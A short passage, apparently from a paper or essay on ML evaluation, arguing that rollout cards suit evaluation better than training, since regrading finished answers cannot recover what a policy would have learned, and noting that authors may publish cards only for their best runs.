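Rollout cards are better suited to evaluation than to training. Anyone can apply a corrected grader to a finished model's answers and get the corrected score. Regrading the answers from a training run shows which rewards were wrong, but not what the policy would have learned from the right ones, because different rewards would have changed its later answers. Repeating the training still requires the starting weights, the loss and all the settings. A card also covers only the runs that its authors choose to publish, so a team that trained ten models could release a flawless card for the best one without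 disclosing the other nine.
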